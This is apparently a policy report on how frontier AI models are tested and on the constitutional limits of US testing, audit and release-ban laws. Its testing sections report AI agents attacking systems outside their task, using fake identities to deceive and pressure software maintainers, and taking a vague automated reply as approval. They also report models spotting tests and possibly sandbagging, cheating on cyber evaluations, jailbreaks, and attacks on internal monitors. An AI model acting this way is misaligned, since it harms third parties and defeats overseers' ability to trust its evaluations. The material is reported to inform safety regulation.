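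But developers can limit outside evaluators' access and stop using them, the Associated Press points out. The FRONTIER Act would license IVOs, which deals with only part of this problem if the developer still chooses and pays the IVO. Congress could instead have the regulator assign the IVO and collect the fee.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a third kind of tester: the federally funded research centres that already do classified work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. They could check the NSA's benchmark and its conclusions, while federal agencies would still make the final decision. This answers Gottheimer's point about clearance fairly well, although a centre that depends on the Defense Department for contracts might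 hesitate to contradict one of the department's agencies.

| | Government institute | Private verifier | Federally funded research centre | Developer's own team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Taxpayers | Usually the developer | Federal contracts | The developer |
| Main strength | Can combine technical and intelligence expertise | Can pay market salaries | Secure facilities and cleared staff | Knows the model best |
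| Access to secrets | Can work in classified settings | Usually limited | Yes | Varies |
| Access to the model | What the law or the developer allows | What the law or the developer allows | What the sponsoring agency can obtain | Complete |
| Main threat to independence | Political pressure | Fear of losing the client | Dependence on the sponsoring agency | Pressure to release the model |

The developer's team will nearly always know the most about a model. An outside tester should therefore check the most important claims and look for what the team had reason to miss, rather than try to repeat all of the team's work.

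### What a tester needs to see

A tester needs the model without its safeguards (UK AISI, for example, switches off developers' cyber classifiers) and also the version the public will get, with safeguards on. Testing the public version also takes skill at attacking safeguards. In February, UK AISI described an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which a tester who knew only older methods might have judged secure.

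Internal test records show what the developer has already tried, and full transcripts show how the model reached its results. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an AI agent had booked the right flight. Such a check could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Records of how the company monitors its own models are useful for the same reason. UK AISI's testers have begun attacking some companies' internal monitors to see how well they work.

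A tester also needs enough computing power. In February, UK AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to estimate the growth of cyber capability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In the institute's hardest test, GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens. The February limit would have stopped it after about 3 percent of that, and the testers would probably have recorded a failure. The longer run cost only $168, so a tester with a small budget can run it as long as the developer doesn't ration access.

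### Three evaluations and what they could support

UK AISI's first simulated network, "The Last Ones", let officials compare models from two companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Both models can take over a small, weakly defended network. A regulator could not conclude that Mythos Preview is more dangerous, because a difference of one attempt in ten may easily be chance. An order restricting only Mythos Preview on the basis of these runs would be hard to defend in court.

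In the second evaluation, done before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI used a simulation to test whether the model would attack software outside the scope of its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none.

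GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and used them to deceive developers. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. When the institute rewrote the instructions to say only certain local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally attacked other systems.

These results would support a demand for better monitoring and containment, particularly while the company uses the model internally. They are weaker evidence about the public version because the testers had switched off the cyber classifiers. The model may also have detected that the test environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result. The institute considers this possibility the test's main limitation.

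The third evaluation, "Zero Energy", simulates a company doing secret commercial research. UK AISI spent five months building it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review its security. Unlike "The Last Ones", it has no planted route for an attacker. The model started with network access but no login credentials. The testers gave it only its objective, which was to recover the research network's scrambled administrator password.

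Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that the institute now says the findings support the view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

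The test also had weaknesses. An error in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network had automated defences but no human defenders, and the testers had turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC as saying the results were not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

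The European Commission can require mitigation only if there is a "serious and substantiated concern", and it could reasonably argue that "Zero Energy" raises one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US Secretary of Commerce would need to find an imminent catastrophic risk. The test in "Zero Energy" probably wouldn't be enough on its own, because it shows what the model can do without safeguards. The Secretary would also need evidence that attackers could get that version, for instance because the developer planned to publish the weights, or that they could easily defeat the safeguards on the public version.

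### What a passed test leaves open

GPT-5.6 Sol failed the "Zero Energy" test in every attempt, yet it was reportedly one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July. A regulator that relied on this test alone would have cleared it. A failed attack can show that one target was too hard under one set of conditions, but other targets may be easier. *When AI leaves the lab*, by British officials, makes the related point that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding of how models perform in the real world.

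Models can also detect that they are being tested. In April, UK AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that detects a test could behave better than usual or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. If it did so only in government tests, officials would misjudge the model however much access the law gave them.

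Other errors can make a model look more capable than it is. In July UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model may score well by using a shortcut the testers overlooked, without having the skill they meant to measure, so somebody has to read the transcripts before a regulator relies on the score.

The institute also says that testers need to spot failures no earlier model has shown, and that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Testers can turn the Hugging Face breach into a test for future models, but they could not easily have designed that test before the breach.

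### When the test itself causes a breach

On July 28, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute's testers had been running seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all. They had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

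In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

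The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no resulting harm. But the activity had begun on July 25, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to treat going beyond its intended scope as the only way to solve the task. The institute acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the agents from succeeding.

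Private testers have also had tests reach the internet. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests in an outside firm's environment, which a configuration mistake had left connected to the internet. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during tests by Irregular that were meant to be isolated. The Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own test, so developers, private firms and a government institute all had tests reach the internet in 2026.

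A law that makes a developer hand over a model without safeguards should therefore also set rules for the tester. UK AISI's own reforms would be a good start. The institute now requires a specific reason for internet access, is introducing live monitoring, and checks that the model can solve the task by the intended route. It ran "Zero Energy", a demanding cyber test, with the internet off, so such tests do not always need a connection.

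### Whether 30 days is enough

Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days for a review, and Gottheimer's bill would allow 30 more. This is long enough for many cyber tests if the tester has already built them. GPT-6 Astra's median run on "Zero Energy" took 42.6 hours, so 12 consecutive runs of that length would take about three weeks. With enough computing power, a tester could run them all at once and finish in a few days.

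But building "Zero Energy" took five months. If the NSA saw a model do something unexpected on the tenth day, it could not build a new test of that kind before the deadline. Some other dangers also take longer to measure. For example, a study of whether a model helps untrained people do dangerous laboratory work would need volunteers and could easily last more than a month.

A fixed deadline would work better if testers had access during development, as evaluators would under the SAFE AI draft. They could then use the 30 days before release to check the final version and its safeguards. They should also test the model again after release, because better tools or a skilled human operator may get more out of it. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes the institute as calling its "Zero Energy" results "a floor, not a ceiling".

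### What result could justify blocking a release

Before officials test a model, they should decide what result would lead them to block it. Otherwise, the company will suspect that they chose the standard with it in mind. The Federation of American Scientists objects that under the June order, the NSA's director helps set the classified threshold and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. At a minimum, a second team should repeat the decisive test. In "Zero Energy", a second team might have noticed the router error before anyone relied on the result.

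The number of runs needed depends on how consistent the results are. Twelve successes in 12 attempts give a 95 percent confidence interval that starts at about 74 percent, so a regulator could say with some confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds under those conditions. A regulator that saw only a few successes in ten attempts should run more before stopping a product.

Officials should also give the same test to models that are already available. If a free model can do the same thing, blocking the new one protects almost nobody. Haigh cites UK AISI's estimate that models with published weights are four to six months behind the frontier, and expects such models to be comparable to Astra during 2027. Blocking a model like Astra might therefore gain less than half a year. That time could be very valuable, but only if hospitals and power companies used it to repair their systems.

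Governments have not yet agreed on standards for these tests. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says UK AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

The hardest choice is whether developers or the government should bear the burden of proof. UK AISI wrote in a letter to the British prime minister that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If that is right, a law requiring developers to prove such systems safe would block all of them, but one requiring the government to prove danger would allow any model whose dangers nobody had learned to test for.

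A legislature could require less evidence for a milder order. If a model passed a hard attack test without its safeguards, and testers then got past the safeguards on the public version, that could justify a delay of a few weeks or a release limited to defenders. To block the model for longer, the government would have to show that the model added a serious danger beyond what existing models posed.

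## Constitutional limits and the conflict between federal and state law

If officials block a model because of a test result, the developer will probably sue, perhaps disputing the test or arguing that the government had no right to demand it. No American court has ruled on a law that compels the testing of a frontier model, so both sides would have to argue from older cases about lawyers' advertisements, scrapyards and pesticides. Congress can also override state laws, even when they are constitutional.

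### Facts, opinions and compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, but it protects them less when they only have to state facts about what they sell. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe litigation costs. A government can require such "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement serves a legitimate interest and is not too burdensome.

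Opinions get stronger protection. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against parts of two state laws because it thought both laws made companies give opinions on contested subjects. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned reports on how social media companies handled hate speech and misinformation, and *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned assessments of whether online services might expose children to harmful content.

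A report that a model completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts states a fact, while a claim that the model poses a catastrophic risk also depends on guesses about who will misuse it and how. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments, so a developer could argue that the state is forcing it to give an opinion about its own product. California could reply that the developer chooses its own danger thresholds and reaches its own conclusion, and that the 2024 cases concerned opinions about lawful speech, while SB 53 concerns weapons and cyberattacks. A legislature could reduce the legal risk by requiring developers to publish only the test conditions and results, and to send their opinions about risk to officials in confidence.

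xAI is now testing these rules in court. On December 29, 2025, it sued over California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish high-level summaries of their training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the company, since renamed SpaceXAI, makes three arguments: that the law compels speech and discriminates against its viewpoint, that it destroys trade secrets, and that it is too vague. The trial judge applied "intermediate scrutiny", which requires a state to show an important interest and a reasonably close fit between that interest and the law. The judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued.

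xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. California says AB 2013 advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, reports, and it also argues for a more lenient standard than the trial judge used. At the hearing on November 18, the Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by November 28, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports.

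A broad ruling for xAI on free-speech grounds could endanger the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. According to Transformer, a ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten them less. A ruling for California would help SB 53 only in part, because the list of data sources required by the challenged law is more factual than the risk assessments required by SB 53. But the state's interest in preventing mass deaths, which supports SB 53, is stronger than its interest in helping consumers choose a chatbot.

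xAI also sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law against algorithmic discrimination. It argued that the law would make it change what its Grok model says and would compel disclosures, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled on it.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

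A ban on releasing a model raises the question of whether publishing it is speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which concerned code that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, a federal appeals court in New York held that computer code is speech, but that the government has more room to regulate what the code does when run. A Ninth Circuit panel had given code more protection in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), ruling for a mathematician who objected to needing an export licence to publish encryption code. The court later withdrew the panel's opinion.

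A developer that publishes a model's weights could compare itself to the mathematician, because researchers study weights and build on them. But nobody can learn much by reading billions of weights, whereas programmers can read source code to learn how a method works. A ban based on a model's ability to break into hospital networks also concerns what the model does. Courts would therefore probably apply something like the *Corley* rule, and a well-supported ban could survive. A company that only sells access to a model on its own servers has an even weaker speech claim, although its users might argue they have a right to receive the answers.

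If a court gave model weights full First Amendment protection, a licensing law would be very hard to defend. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) allowed a state to review films before release only if the censor decided quickly, bore the burden of proof and obtained a prompt court decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could last 45 days before any court reviewed the evidence. Anthropic's proposal to make the Commerce Department ask a judge first would fit *Freedman* much better.

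A developer could also object on free speech grounds if a compelled test required it to build a version of the model without safeguards. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never settled the question. The argument would not help a developer that already had such a version, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

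### Inspecting a business

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. Inspectors can get one by showing that the inspection follows a neutral plan, even without evidence of a violation. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court added that a business must usually have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand for its records before it is punished for refusing.

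The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, but said in *Patel* that it had recognised only four: alcohol, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. It is doubtful that frontier AI would qualify as a fifth, because the oldest state law on it took effect less than a year ago.

If Congress let CAISI demand a model on the spot and fine any developer that refused, the law would probably be unconstitutional under *Patel*. It would be much more likely to survive if the developer could first ask a judge to check that the test was within the statute and reasonably limited. This review might take several days, but officials can act without a warrant in a true emergency.

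Congress could not avoid the Fourth Amendment just by having a private auditor do the work. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated drug tests that private railways ran under federal rules as government searches. An IVO with compulsory access to a developer's systems might count as the government's agent for the same reason. A scheduled audit with a published scope would be easier to defend than a surprise inspection.

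### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this property can include trade secrets. Monsanto had given the government health and safety data in order to sell pesticides. The Court held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep secret, but not for disclosing data submitted when the rules already allowed disclosure.

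Weights and unpublished training methods would probably qualify as trade secrets. But a confidential test lets the developer keep its secret, so the claim would be fairly weak unless officials leaked or published what they learned. A law could also state in advance what testers may see and who will receive their findings. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice worries that compulsory audits could put trade secrets at risk, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

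A developer's best case may be *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special government benefit for which farmers had to give up part of their crop. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous chemicals. The developer would argue that its model is an ordinary product like raisins, and the government would argue that a model able to attack hospitals is closer to a pesticide. Even if the developer won, a court would normally award it money and let the federal test go ahead.

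### When an agency needs clear permission

An agency can also lose in court because Congress never gave it the power it claims. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. A president who used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about military supply, to require licences for every frontier model would have trouble finding that authorisation in the Act. Commerce could face the same objection if it turned its June letter to Anthropic into a general licensing system.

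The government would answer that these are national security measures. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security. But in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held that an emergency-powers law did not let the president impose tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

Congress can remove this objection by writing the power into a statute, as the FRONTIER Act would do for emergency orders. The agency would still have only the powers the statute grants. For example, a power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk would not let Commerce require a licence for every release.

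### The federal campaign against state AI laws

A valid federal law displaces any state law that conflicts with it, even one that survives all these challenges. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration then tried to restrain the states without a new statute.

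Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, ordered the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The department created the task force in January. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that it planned to argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations or are otherwise illegal. States with AI laws that the administration considers "onerous" can also lose some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

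Congress can override state law by statute, as it did when it barred states from regulating airline prices and routes, but the DOJ's AI Litigation Task Force has to win in court (Mondaq, *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, 2026). It would have a hard case against SB 53. There is no federal frontier AI statute for SB 53 to conflict with, and the argument that the law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce has been weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

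The task force's clearest target so far has been Colorado, where the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit and argued that the state law itself required discrimination. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law could implicitly override a law like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no such authority. A federal regulation can override state law if Congress has authorised the agency to issue it, but a policy statement is not a regulation.

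The administration has had more success with political pressure. In February the White House told a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, and called it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado's replacement law is milder than the original, and EPIC says it dropped important testing requirements.

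The campaign has not stopped legislators elsewhere. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by June, states were increasingly regulating AI. Illinois enacted its frontier law in July. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote and plans to bring his bill back.

### From a three-year ban to a federal floor

Congress could preempt state AI laws, which the executive order cannot do. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model. DLA Piper notes that the draft defined development as what a developer does or directs before deployment. States could still have enforced laws of general applicability and rules for the use of AI.

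The line between development and deployment would have been hard to draw, because a release report describes tests done during development but the developer publishes it at deployment. According to a document from Representative Lori Trahan's office, the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and AB 2013 would be preempted. Roll Call points out that the draft made no distinction between the two.

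The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July has a narrower clause, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. It would exempt general laws, rules for users of AI, protections for minors and the state's own purchasing. California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive because it relies on general laws about unfair competition and public nuisance. OpenAI could still argue that a court order to report or audit its tests would in effect be a new obligation.

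The clause does not expressly list state tests and release bans among its three areas, so it might displace the mildest state laws while allowing stricter ones. But a developer would surely argue that a compulsory state test is a form of risk transparency and is therefore covered.

Trahan's revision of November 19 would turn the clause into a federal floor, a minimum that states could exceed. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors took the same approach that day with a proposal that is "a floor – not a ceiling", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu is drafting a testing and disclosure bill that would also set a floor, Broadband Breakfast reports. As of December 4, lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones, according to AP.

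If federal law sets only a floor, somebody has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a federal law required developers to report any loss of control within 15 days, and a state law required a report within 72 hours, but only if somebody was injured. The state's deadline is shorter, but the federal law covers more incidents. Congress could settle this by requiring the laws to be compared one duty at a time. A developer would then report a loss of control that injured somebody within 72 hours and any other loss of control within 15 days.

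### One national rule or stronger state laws

One argument for a single national rule is that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so if states defined covered models or incidents differently, the strictest state could in practice set policy for the whole country. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, says inconsistent rules are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

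CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the cost of three similar laws that apply to a few very large developers.

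The main argument for state laws is that states have acted and Congress has not. Fiefia calls states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can copy. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Fiefia says three years is "a lifetime in AI". Within a few months, models became able to attack whole simulated networks, but under the freeze a state that found a gap in 2027 might have to wait until 2030 to close it.

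The two sides are closer on frontier models than on AI in general. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep matters such as deepfakes and fraud for the states. The National Governors Association proposed a similar division on November 22, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Frontier safety is therefore a reasonable subject for a national rule, but only once Congress has one to offer. Until then, a freeze on state laws would leave developers bound only by voluntary promises. A federal floor would be safer at first because states could still make up for a weak federal law. Congress could replace the floor with a single standard later if state laws actually began to conflict.

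### Four mandates compared

Suppose tests show that a developer's unreleased model can break into hospital networks, and Congress is considering four mandates. The developer might have to report the result to Commerce in confidence, admit a private auditor every year, give CAISI the model without its safeguards, or keep the model off the market until Commerce approved it. The table shows how serious each constitutional objection to these mandates would be.

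| Objection | Reporting duty | Mandatory audit | Compelled government test | Release ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled speech | Weak for facts, stronger for published opinions | Weak if the auditor writes the findings | Weak, unless the developer must write new code | Weak |
| Release as protected speech | None | None | None, if release need not wait | Serious for published weights |
| Fourth Amendment | Weak | Moderate | Serious without a chance to go to court first | Weak |
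| Trade secrets | Weak if confidential | Moderate | Moderate, and serious if secrets leak | Weak |
| No clear permission, if an agency acts without a new statute | Moderate | Serious | Serious | Most serious |

The reporting duty is the easiest to defend. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks report large cash transactions to the government. A company also could not refuse to report by claiming a privilege against self-incrimination, because companies have no such privilege. Congress would have the strongest case if it required companies to report only facts, such as what the model did, under what conditions and with which safeguards.

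An audit would be the next most likely to survive a constitutional challenge, if Congress fixed its scope and protected the developer's secrets. The compelled test could probably survive too, but only if the developer could go to a judge before facing a fine. The release ban would need the most safeguards, including a deadline, written evidence and a quick court decision. Even with these, its survival would be uncertain if the developer wanted to publish its weights.

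A state could enact the same four mandates without permission from Congress, but Congress could preempt them. The FRONTIER Act's July clause would probably block the state's reporting duty, which is the easiest of the four to defend under the Constitution. Trahan's floor would preserve that duty if it were stricter than the federal rule.
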